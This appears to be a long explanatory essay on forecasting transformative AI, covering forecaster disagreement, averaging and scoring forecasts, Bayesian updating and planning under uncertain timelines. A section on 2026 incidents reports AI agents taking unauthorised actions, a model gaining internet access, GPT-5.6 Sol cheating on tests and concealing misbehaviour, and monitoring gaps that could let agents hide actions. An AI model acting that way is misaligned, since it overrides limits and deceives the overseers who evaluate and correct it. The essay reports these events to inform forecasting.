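People agree more about how much AI will change the world than about whether AI will end it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to compare AI's impact by 2040 with that of past technologies, on a scale invented by Nate Silver. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance to an impact like that of electricity, 24% to one like that of agriculture and 11% to one like the rise of humans. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%. Both groups therefore gave about a one-in-three chance to an impact smaller than electricity's, and about the same chance to one much larger.

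The same two groups, AI experts and superforecasters, disagree about catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. For AI killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the experts' median was 12% and the superforecasters' was about 2%. The participants had spent months exchanging arguments and could win prizes for persuading each other, but they hardly converged.

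Some of the organisers then tried to find out why. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and debate. At the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%.

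Little of the disagreement came from misunderstanding, since each side could describe the other's views fairly well. The two groups expected fairly similar things to happen by 2030 but disagreed about the decades after that. The sceptics expected very powerful AI to take longer and society to adapt as it came, and they wanted much stronger evidence before they would believe in an unprecedented disaster. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included severe harm short of extinction, the medians were much closer, at about 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

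Much of the apparent dispute over whether AI is dangerous is therefore about when it will become dangerous, so it is risky to treat timing and outcome as separate questions. For example, a sceptic who came to expect superintelligence by 2030 would lose one of her main reasons for putting the probability of catastrophe at 0.12%.

### Averaging other people's forecasts

The simplest way to turn forecasters' disagreement into a distribution is to average their probabilities. Suppose three forecasters give 50%, 20% and 5% chances of arrival by 2030. A reader who trusts them equally would put the chance at (50 + 20 + 5) / 3, or 25%. Doing the same for every year gives her a complete distribution, usually wider than a typical individual forecast because it keeps both the early peak of one and the long tail of another. Ord thinks people could do a lot worse than to combine Kokotajlo's, Ajeya Cotra's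 and Ege Erdil's forecasts this way. Their forecasts can be meaningfully averaged because in 2023 all three answered the same question, about when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. The dates in the table above answer different questions, so they shouldn't be averaged.

The method of averaging matters most when the probabilities are small. The plain average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. Some forecasters prefer to convert probabilities into odds and take the geometric mean, which gives about 1.7%. The plain average suits a reader who thinks one of the two groups is right but has no idea which. The geometric mean suits a reader who thinks each group has some of the evidence and the truth is a compromise. Neither group moved much in eight weeks, so the first view seems closer to the truth, but a reader can't settle the choice from the participants' figures, and it changes the answer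 sixfold.

#### When one forecaster knows more

Suppose a coin lies under a cup. Two people give heads a 50% chance, and a third, who has looked, gives it 100%. The average is 67%, which is silly if the third person is honest, because averaging treats not having looked as evidence for 50%.

Nobody knows what will happen with AI, but some people have seen more evidence than others. METR's investigators saw Anthropic's internal data, and a panel surveyed in the spring could not have known what the investigators would find. A reader has good reason to give more weight to forecasts that account for the new evidence. If she gives the forecaster at 50% twice the weight of each of the other two, her average rises from 25% to about 31%.

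But people can interpret the same evidence differently. Mowshowitz saw the same findings as Lifland's team and was less sure about 2027. The investigators measured how fast one company is progressing, which isn't enough to tell when it will reach very strong AI.

#### When forecasters share their evidence

An average of ten forecasts may reflect far fewer than ten independent opinions. Suppose eight people rely on the same model and say 60%, while two others work separately and say 10%. The plain average is 50%, but it falls to 27% if the eight are counted as one opinion.

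The alarm of November 2026 is an example of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo, Cotra and the OpenAI board member Paul Christiano, who are all more frightened than before. The magazine describes their circle as a small world and notes that Cotra and Christiano are married. Cotra's employer wrote the heavily redacted report that influenced many of the others. Three warnings that rely on one report are stronger evidence than a single warning, because three people have examined the reasoning, but they are not three times as strong.

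Averaging people's forecasts can give an answer too close to 50% when their evidence is independent. Suppose three people each start at 50%, and each finds independent evidence that raises her estimate to 70%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they justify odds of (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is 93%. If all three had read the same article, the right answer would still be 70%. A reader who sees only the three estimates can't tell whether the evidence was shared, and has to ask the forecasters how they reached them.

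### What a narrow forecast risks

A scoring rule can show how much an overly narrow forecast hurts a forecaster's score. Suppose we know that an event will happen within the next 25 years. One forecaster spreads her credence evenly, at 4% a year. Another puts 90% on a particular three-year window (30% a year) and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining 22 years (about 0.45% a year).

On the logarithmic score, the narrow forecaster beats the even one by ln(0.30 / 0.04), or about 2.01, if the event falls in the window. If it falls outside, she loses by ln(0.04 / 0.0045), or about 2.17. If q is the true chance of the window, she comes out ahead on average only when:

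2.01 × q > 2.17 × (1 − q), or q > 52%

The table compares her with someone who gives the window its true chance and spreads the rest evenly. Both scores are averages relative to the even spread.

| True chance of the three-year window | 90% on the window | True chance on the window |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.92 | +0.11 |
| 52% | 0.00 | +0.47 |
| 60% | +0.34 | +0.65 |
| 90% | +1.60 | +1.60 |

Someone who puts 90% on 2027 to 2029 therefore scores better than a person who claims to know nothing about the timing only if the true chance is above 52%. But the even spread gives those three years only 12%, so it is a poor forecast if they really are much likelier than other years. If the true chance is 60%, the 90% forecast is overconfident but still scores better than the even spread. The rule rewards forecasts for having the right width, not for being narrow or wide.

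Transformative AI will arrive only once, so we can't judge from the outcome whether a forecaster's probabilities about it were calibrated. If it arrives in 2028, a forecaster who gave a narrow range around that year will look skilled, even if the chance was 15%. To measure calibration, we need many smaller questions that have already been settled.

### How forecasters have done

Most people who forecast AI progress in the past two years underestimated it. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts from several groups with what happened. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still expected too little. The table combines some of his examples with results from the Forecasting Research Institute.

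| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Experts: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33%, after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest METR horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue at the end of 2026, as an annual rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
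| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | Perhaps September 2026, if the proof holds up |

The first of these results is less dramatic than it looks. The test had only 15 problems, and the new model solved five, while the leading models before it had each solved one. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out that those earlier models had not all solved the same one, and together had solved three. The number of problems solved by at least one model therefore rose from three to five.

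Predictions of early arrival have also failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five well-known predictions as settled by September. Only one had come true, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and the prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The site tracks the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most, so its one-in-five success rate doesn't represent forecasters in general. Todd thinks company leaders have recently been only a little too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

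The experts' underestimates were mostly about benchmarks and revenue, whereas the bold predictions that failed were about AI doing whole jobs. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment or GDP by now. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work than extrapolated benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing. Surprisingly fast benchmark progress is therefore a reason to expect earlier dates, but a weaker reason when the forecast is about jobs than when it is about benchmarks.

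Todd says his benchmark forecasts missed because progress had sped up in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. If other forecasters did the same, one mistake about the trend caused errors on many questions at once. Forecasters who make this kind of mistake need to shift their whole distribution, because widening it equally in both directions would also put more credence on slow progress.

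Three of Todd's five formal forecasts landed inside his intervals, but five results are weak evidence about calibration. If those were 80% intervals and the questions were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer inside about 26% of the time.

Nobody has a long track record of forecasting events decades ahead. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. We don't know how much of that skill holds for forecasts 25 years ahead.

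Forecasters' revisions are another reason to keep expectations wide. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's previous model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland had each moved their median earlier by about a year and a half. Hassabis said in December 2025 that AGI might be five to ten years away, and by October 2026 he was saying two to three. (The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) notes that outlets disagree about how his estimate changed in between.) People can be right to change their minds, but a median that moves by years within months should have a wide interval around it.

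Some forecasters allow for this explicitly. Brendan Halstead, one of Lifland's co-authors, found in August that the team's model gave automated coding a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident, Lifland and colleagues explain, so he lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. An allowance for error should widen the forecast range at both the early and late ends, although people often assume that unknown problems will mostly cause delays. That autumn, the team inferred a speed-up from METR's report, and even its fastest model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance to one that large.

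### Breadth as an excuse

A wide distribution can come from a lot of thought or from none. It is easy to say "some time between 2027 and 2060", and few events in the next few years could make that forecast look wrong. Ord accepts that a policymaker might sum up Kokotajlo's distribution as having "no idea when it will happen", though he thinks this understates what the distribution contains.

Two people can give the same interval for when very strong AI will arrive and still disagree about how likely it is to arrive soon. Both might give 2027 to 2060 as their 80% interval, while one puts 15% on arrival before 2030 and the other puts 45%. They should then disagree about nearly every urgent decision. Someone who has only an interval still has to do the most important part of the work, which is to decide how likely arrival is in each period. She can start by filling in a table with a credence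 for each one.

She can then use her distribution to give probabilities on questions that will be settled soon, such as how long METR's task horizons will be in a year, or whether AI will be running a particular company's research without human direction. The answers may show that she was wrong. If she can't say how the next two years would look different if transformative AI were coming in 2029 rather than 2045, her distribution is wide because she hasn't examined the evidence. Somebody who has examined it may still end up with an 80% interval of several decades, as Kokotajlo did.

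### Which arguments reach the reader

It is also hard to decide how wide expectations about outcomes should be because the arguments people hear are not a fair sample of those that exist. The forecaster Nuño Sempere thinks this has inflated estimates of doom. A small, intelligent community has spent years finding and refining arguments that AI will be catastrophic, and when he wrote, no comparable community had put the same effort into the other side. People who find the case absurd usually work on something else rather than spend a career refuting it.

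Suppose there are ten good arguments on each side. If the worried community has found eight of its ten, and the sceptics have found three of theirs, an honest newcomer who hears all eleven will think the case for doom is much stronger than the case against it. Debate makes this worse. Each newcomer arrives with her own objection, and someone who has answered it many times can win her over, even if the newcomers' objections together would make a good case. One of Sempere's colleagues compares this to Christian apologists, many of whom sincerely feel that their opponents have never heard the best arguments.

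This undermines the inference from "I have heard no good answer" to "there is no good answer". The colleague adds that it doesn't show the view is wrong, since defenders of evolution also keep long lists of replies to creationists. Sempere also distrusts the social pressure he saw around him, and suspects that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area become more worried partly because of the people around them. He put the chance of doom by 2070 at about 10%, and thought 70% or 80% was probably wrong. In the same post, he gave only about a 40% chance that people would be able to build advanced power-seeking AI at a reasonable cost by 2070, which looks low after the progress since then.

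The imbalance Sempere described has probably shrunk. Marcus, Narayanan, Kapoor and the founders of Mechanize have all published detailed cases against the pessimists, and AI companies can fund reassuring arguments when it suits them. A reader in 2026 may be hearing too much from either side, depending on whom she follows. Sempere's point gives her a reason to move an extreme estimate towards the middle, but not a way to know how far. To find out, she could ask a capable person who doubts the danger to spend a month building the best case against it, and see whether her usual replies still answer it.

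## How far should new evidence move a wide view?

Carlsmith soon abandoned his 5% estimate of catastrophe. It implied a risk of only about 8% if people built the dangerous kind of system. But when he imagined facing a machine that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more worried than an 8% risk would warrant. He examined the mistake in his essay "Predictable Updating About AI Risk" (2023).

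The essay describes a familiar pattern in which a company releases a better model, people try it, and many who weren't worried about AI become worried. That makes sense for anyone who hadn't expected such a good model so soon. But someone who already expects AI to keep improving, and knows that she will be frightened when it does, should be more worried now.

### Today's credence is an average of tomorrow's

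Suppose a reader thinks the next big model is 80% likely to be what Carlsmith calls "scary smart". If it is, she will put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her credence today should then be:

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

Every future with a catastrophe either contains the scary model or doesn't, so the two parts must add up to the whole. For any claim H and any evidence E:

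P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

The right-hand side is the average of the credences she might hold after looking, weighted by how likely she is to hold each. If she says 10% today because the model is still only an idea, she contradicts herself.

A rational person can predict which way she will probably change her mind, as long as the average change she expects is zero. This reader has an 80% chance of becoming more worried, by 8 points, and a 20% chance of becoming less worried, by 32 points. These changes average to zero because 0.8 × 8 equals 0.2 × 32.

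Carlsmith borrows another example from the researcher Katja Grace. A boat is heading down a river that is 80% likely to have a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8% today. The passengers will probably see no sign at the first mile, and the risk will then be 10%. Someone who expects AGI and thinks it will probably go well is in a similar position. Her worry can reasonably creep up as AGI approaches and fall later if all goes well. But if expected news like the missing sign takes her from 8% to 50%, either she is overreacting or the 8% was too low.

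The averaging rule also limits how far a credence is likely to rise. Suppose a reader's credence in catastrophe is 1%, and that in some fraction q of her possible futures it reaches 10% at some point. If she is well calibrated, catastrophe follows in a tenth of those futures. That tenth can't exceed the 1% of all futures that contain a catastrophe, so:

q × 10% ≤ 1%, or q ≤ 10%

A credence has at most a 1/x chance of ever growing to x times its size, so it has at most an even chance of doubling. Someone with a very small credence must therefore be very confident that they will never see evidence that makes it large. David Thorstad, whose estimate of 0.00002% was the lowest among the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, should give at most a one in 10,000 chance to ever seeing evidence that raises it to 0.2%. The same limit applies to pessimists, so someone who is 99% sure of doom should give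 at most a 10% chance to ever being as low as 90%.

A reader who finds that she has exceeded the limit shouldn't lower her new estimate just to match the old one, because the old one may have been wrong, as Carlsmith decided his was.

### How much movement is normal?

The rule can also show whether someone changes her mind too often. In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa considers a person who will eventually learn the answer and whose credence starts at p and moves in steps of size s until then. On average, she will take p × (1 − p) / s² steps.

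| Credence today | Steps of 1 point | Steps of 5 points | Steps of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 36 | 9 |
| 50% | 2,500 | 100 | 25 |

If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, someone who gives an event a 50% chance should expect to change their estimate by one point about five times a week, or by five points about ten times a year. One commenter had been moving about five points every one to three weeks, and concluded from this calculation that they were updating too much.

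Another commenter objected that evidence may not arrive evenly. If a disaster would come without warning, credence in it should fall by about a tenth of a point each quiet week, then jump when it strikes. He and Kwa agreed that evidence could arrive either way. They also advised against trying to change one's credence every week, because fixating on single news articles is a poor way to forecast.

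### When a gut reaction carries information

Carlsmith had expected language models to improve fast, but part of him was still surprised when he tried the new ones. He took this as a sign that his feelings had lagged behind his beliefs. Feeling calm about AI is therefore weak evidence that it is safe, since nobody has experienced superintelligence.

A gut feeling of alarm can be just as unreliable. Carlsmith once opened a paper about 25 AI characters living in a simulated town, and felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation. But a friend had predicted such simulations months earlier, and Carlsmith had agreed. The picture of the town made the idea vivid, but he learned nothing new from it. Similarly, a person with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once she is on board, but that is no reason to raise her estimate before she boards.

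A reader can ask whether she has just seen something her earlier estimate didn't allow for. Suppose a chatbot pleads with her in a moving voice. If she would have predicted a year ago that companies would build such voices, her alarm probably comes from how vivid the experience was. But if the chatbot solves a problem in her own field that she would have bet it couldn't solve, her surprise is informative.

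### Bayes' rule, starting from 10%

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false:

odds after = odds before × P(E given H) / P(E given not H)

A credence of 10% in a claim is odds of 1 to 9. If new evidence is three times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds become 3 to 9, which is 25%. If the evidence is only 1.5 times as likely, the odds become 1.5 to 9, or about 14%.

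A reader should also update when the evidence doesn't appear. Suppose the stronger evidence is an event with a 60% chance of happening if the claim is true and 20% if it is false. The chance of the event not happening is then 40% if the claim is true and 80% if it is false, so if it doesn't happen, a reader who started at 10% should drop to about 5%. Before she knew the outcome, she had a 24% chance of rising to 25% and a 76% chance of falling to about 5%. Weighted by those chances, the average is 10%, the same as her starting estimate.

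The arithmetic of Bayesian updating is easier than estimating the likelihoods that go into it. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, an essay on the use of Bayes' rule in debates about AI, argues that people must be able to imagine each hypothesis as true, in enough detail to say what else would then happen. This is easy for a biased coin, but a person who finds the idea of an AI takeover absurd will struggle to say what 2026 would have looked like if one were coming, so she has no sound basis for her likelihood ratio.

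### The incidents and pauses of 2026

AI agents carried out several widely reported hacking incidents in 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. In September, one of its research models gained limited access to the internet. The company paused training its most capable models, tightened security and resumed training on 1 October. It also abandoned plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

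These events bear on some trajectories much more than others. The table gives one reasonable reading.

| Possible trajectory | After the incidents | After the pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Agents do serious damage before anyone builds superintelligence | More likely | Slightly less likely |
| AI comes to seek lasting power over people | Slightly more likely | About the same |
| Companies fix faults after each visible failure | About the same | More likely |
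| Rival companies or countries agree to a long halt | Slightly more likely | About the same |
| Transformative AI arrives before 2030 | About the same | About the same |

In the second row, a reader might give incidents like these a 90% chance of having happened by now if AI systems were going to seek lasting power. She might still give them 60% if they weren't, because agents trained to finish tasks will sometimes take forbidden shortcuts, and companies make ordinary security mistakes. The ratio is 1.5, which raises her probability that AI systems will seek lasting power from 10% to 14%. Her figures are guesses, but she shouldn't raise the ratio just because an incident was horrifying.

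It can be unclear even which way new evidence should move a view. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated on tests and, in some incidents, concealed its misbehaviour. METR took some comfort from the fact that OpenAI had noticed and disclosed the problems, which suggested that it would notice worse ones. METR would worry more if future models showed far less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to hide it.

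Under the averaging rule, a person who would be alarmed by good behaviour on tests must be somewhat reassured by visible misbehaviour.

OpenAI then reported good behaviour. Its *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This result should reassure a reader only a little, because OpenAI designed the test and sells the model, and because a model that had learned to recognise the test would score 0%, just as a well-behaved one would.

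METR's comfort in June also depended on OpenAI's ability to notice trouble. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, though the two groups haven't verified the fixes. A reader who felt reassured in June should now feel somewhat less so.

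The September pause shows that a leading company will stop for a while after a visible failure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports that documented staff time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, growing faster after the July incident. But a company might pause for a few weeks whether or not it would halt for a year to avoid disaster. The pause is therefore little evidence of what OpenAI would do if stopping meant losing its lead, and no evidence about failures that nobody notices.

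### One model with three task horizons

METR also tried to measure the task horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended on how METR treated the model's cheating. Sol sometimes exploited faults in the test or used forbidden methods, and METR detected this more often than in any other public model it had tested the same way.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% task horizon | 95% confidence interval |
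|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares this spread to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for a barefoot person and over 3,000 when she puts on boots. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

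Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about 4.6 doublings, or some 19 months of progress at the recent pace of one doubling every 129 days. Someone who quotes only the lowest or highest figure can therefore make AI look a year and a half further behind or ahead without stating anything false. Averaging the three figures wouldn't help, because they are three ways of scoring the same attempts. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol wasn't significantly beyond the best existing models.

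An unmeasurable result like this seems about as likely if transformative AI is coming in 2029 as if it is coming in 2045, so it should hardly move a reader's timeline. The cheating itself is better evidence about whether AI does what its makers intend.

### Dull series and dramatic weeks

Evidence is most useful when we would expect different results from different trajectories. If AI is about to take over AI research, the speed-up METR found at Anthropic should continue, appear at other companies and extend to work that computers can't grade. If transformative AI is decades away, the speed-up should probably fade as researchers run short of computing power for experiments or of tasks with checkable answers.

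One measurement can't show which is happening. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR wouldn't rule out a true speed-up as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but with a lot of uncertainty. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but isn't confident, because its understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

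In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says the report made him much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an "intelligence explosion" will follow, in which progress keeps accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. People tend to draw these conclusions together, but an explosion requires a feedback loop in which better models do more research work, that work increases total research effort, and the extra effort produces better models. Davidson sees the report as strong evidence for the first link. On the second, he sees it as evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power already holds research back severely, though it could do so later.

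The same report should also change people's views by different amounts. Mowshowitz made only minor changes because he had expected roughly this result. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so he had more to revise. Mowshowitz thinks that anyone who makes a major change now must have made a mistake before. That is often true, but someone whose earlier view was reasonable may also need to make a major change if something unlikely happens.

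OpenAI's figures on its own research are duller but may be more useful over time. OpenAI estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A reader should expect automated research sooner if those rates pass 90% next year and success on longer tasks follows, and later if they level off at 55%. Naam doubts benchmark trends partly because OpenAI's internal task horizon grew slowly from June to October.

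AI models' judgement is also worth tracking. METR's update of 20 November included open-ended work in which AI models were asked to design new evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If they found a third of the designs useful a year from now, that would be important evidence of progress in a kind of work where AI has lagged.

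A well-publicized launch can be weak evidence that transformative AI is close, because companies launch record-breaking models with grand claims every few months and would do so on almost any trajectory of AI progress. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would look back on about this time as the moment AGI was created. The company announced a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar puzzle environments. With neutral test software the score was 62.7%, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. That is still a large advance. But if a reader starts with a 10% probability that transformative AI is close, and thinks such a launch has a 95% chance of happening if it is and a 90% chance if it isn't, she should move only to 10.5%.

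Suppose a forecaster who puts the chance that transformative AI is close at 10% sees four quarterly readings of one company's index, each 1.5 times as likely if it is close as if it is not. If the readings are independent, together they multiply her odds by about 5, which raises her probability to 36%. That is the most they could justify, because the readings may share the same faults.

Thresholds can make a slow change look dramatic. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private report put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Someone who read "not yet" in August and "about twice as fast" in November could easily think there had been a large change in between.

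### How updating goes wrong

A reader can mistakenly count one event many times. Infobae, ETV Bharat, The Indian Express, Mother Jones and Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) all covered METR's report on Anthropic. If the report justifies multiplying her odds by 1.5, and she does so again for each article, she goes from 10% to 46% instead of 14%. She probably won't do this on paper, but growing more alarmed with each article can have the same effect.

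Related events can lead someone to count the same evidence twice. If an AI agent escapes and the escape causes a pause, the pause adds little to what she already learned from the escape about how AI behaves. The essay on Bayesian updating gives a reassuring example. Someone surprised that companies can train a language model to behave well may be right to change her view. But she shouldn't make the same change again for every new paper on steering such models, because the first result already made most of the later ones likely.

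**Moving in only one direction.** Suppose a reader goes from 10% to 25% when the event in the Bayes example happens, but stays at 10% when it doesn't. Her average credence afterwards is 13.6%, so even before she knows whether the event will happen, she expects to become more worried. If she repeats this every few months, she will become very worried whether or not the danger is real. Carlsmith recalls a worried person saying in 2018 that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort. A sceptic makes the opposite mistake if she treats each quiet year as proof of safety and each incident as a mere bug.

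Carlsmith suspects that embarrassment, loyalty and status stop more people from changing their minds than respect for their earlier reasoning does. A person whose friends all expect superintelligence in 2027 may find it awkward to put the chance at 20%, and so may someone who has spent years mocking "doomers". Carlsmith thinks we shouldn't make fun of people who change their minds. It also helps to commit privately in advance. Before METR's next report on Anthropic, a reader could write down how much she would change her estimate if the speed-up were 1.2, and how much if it were 3.

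## How can anyone plan when very different futures are credible?

People can update carefully on every report and still give real weight both to very strong AI arriving before 2030 and to it arriving after 2040. Students have to choose careers and ministers have to set budgets despite this uncertainty. In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord describes two mistakes common among policymakers in this position.

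One approach is for planners to pick whichever credible future they prefer, like Ord's mayor beside the volcano. If the eruption is ten years away, the town has time to build barriers against the lava. If it is next spring, only an evacuation plan will help.

The other mistake is to wait until the experts agree. Waiting makes sense when the answer will come in time to be useful, but Ord thinks the uncertainty will probably last until transformative AI is almost here. By then, a government will have time only for blunt emergency measures, so a decision to wait is in effect a decision to rely on them.

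### A book that takes five years to matter

Ord recommends hedging by putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least ready for it. He thinks governments, universities and civil society do too little of this, but he suspects that some people who already work on the risks of AI have gone beyond hedging and are betting on early arrival.

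Ord uses his own work as an example. A book needs about five years to have an effect, because the author has to plan it, find a publisher and write it, and then readers need time to absorb it. He used to think it was too late to start another. But he gives transformative AI only about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a new book would keep about 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. An author should probably switch to another project if it is worth 90% as much and would be ready in six months, but should write the book if the next-best project is worth a third as much.

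The same reasoning applies to doctorates, new organisations, new fields of research and careers in government. In 2009, Ord helped found Giving What We Can, a group for people who donate much of their income. It now has more than 10,000 members. He recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years ago, when Dafoe was still trying to create the field of "AI governance". These examples show how much a slow project can achieve, but they are all successes. A fair estimate would also count the organisations that soon closed and the books that few people read.

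### The case for concentrating on early arrival

Some people accept Ord's wide distribution and still think most people working on AI risk should focus on early arrival. Few people are preparing for it, so each additional person makes more difference. An early arrival is also more dangerous, because there is less time to make AI safe. And it is easier to prepare for, since we already know the likely companies, technology and political leaders.

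Whether this is right depends on how much more a person could achieve if AI came early. Suppose a researcher gives early arrival a 20% chance. She should plan mainly for early arrival only if her work would do more than four times as much good in that case as it would if AI came late, because 0.2 × 4 equals 0.8 × 1. If she gave early arrival a 50% chance, her work would only have to do more good in the early case than in the late one. People can therefore agree with Ord about the evidence and reject his advice, or disagree about the evidence and accept his advice.

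Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) examines that multiplier by comparing scenarios in which AI research is fully automated in 2027, 2035 and 2045. It accepts that early arrival is more neglected and more dangerous, but adds that people can do more if they have longer to prepare. For example, a community whose resources grow by 10% to 25% a year would have two to six times as much after eight more years. People would also understand the problem better by then.

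The best date to prepare for depends on the work:

- **Preventing an AI takeover.** This work probably does most good if AI research is automated in two to ten years. Researchers and policymakers who already know the subject should lean towards the early end. Donors should lean towards the later end, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a hurry.
- **Improving a future in which no takeover happens.** An example is stopping a small group from using obedient AI to seize a country. This work probably does most good if automation is more than ten years away, since humanity is then more likely to avoid a takeover and live to benefit.

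The comparison also includes an estimate that, if people avoid a takeover, the future is worth 30% to 50% more with automation by 2035 than by 2027. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the later case would therefore do as much good as reducing it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points in the earlier one. These figures rest on guesses about matters such as how much influence China will have in 2045, and Forethought calls the work a rough research note. It is more convincing as a list of considerations than as a calculation.

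People who favour preparing for early arrival also make the good point that their work often keeps its value if AI comes late. A team that learns to test today's models can test later ones too. Work that assumes late arrival is less often useful if AI comes early. For example, a treaty that takes 15 years to negotiate does nothing in 2028. But some slow work can't wait either. If nobody starts training Chinese safety researchers until 2034, there will be very few of them in 2035.

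### Planning with several scenarios

Scenario planners describe several very different futures and try out the same plan in each. They usually start by choosing features of the future that are both important and uncertain, and giving each a few possible values. Then they combine the values, discard combinations that make no sense, and write up a handful that differ from one another.

The research group Convergence Analysis gives an example with nine scenarios, which combine three dates for AGI (about 5 years, about 20 years, and no sign of it) with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe. Considering date and difficulty together can change which date someone prefers. Someone might prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in 5, but prefer 5 if safety turns out to be easy, because the benefits would come sooner.

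The number of combinations of features soon becomes unmanageable. One study of European competition law used six features, which gave 486 combinations, so it mostly examined the features one at a time. Another study used 14 features, which gave more than 15 million combinations. It surveyed experts and used a computer to find four clusters among the answers.

#### The British scenarios

British civil servants used a method of this kind for the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which appeared in June. Their first set, from 2023, had five uncertainties with two extremes each, or 32 combinations. They cut these to 13 that seemed coherent, and experts voted for the five most varied and informative. The new set has six uncertainties:

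- How capable will AI become?
- Who will build it, and who will have access to it?
- Will it stay under control, and how badly will people misuse it?
- How widely will people use it?
- Will it replace workers or help them?
- Will countries cooperate?

| Scenario | AI's abilities by 2030 | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of mental tasks | Little disruption, and most harms are contained |
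| Open Frontier | The same | Models that anyone can download nearly match the best, and misuse is widespread |
| Augmented Growth | As good as most people at most mental tasks | The economy booms, with people still involved in most work |
| Transformation Economy | The same | Many office workers lose their jobs, and most of the profits go abroad |
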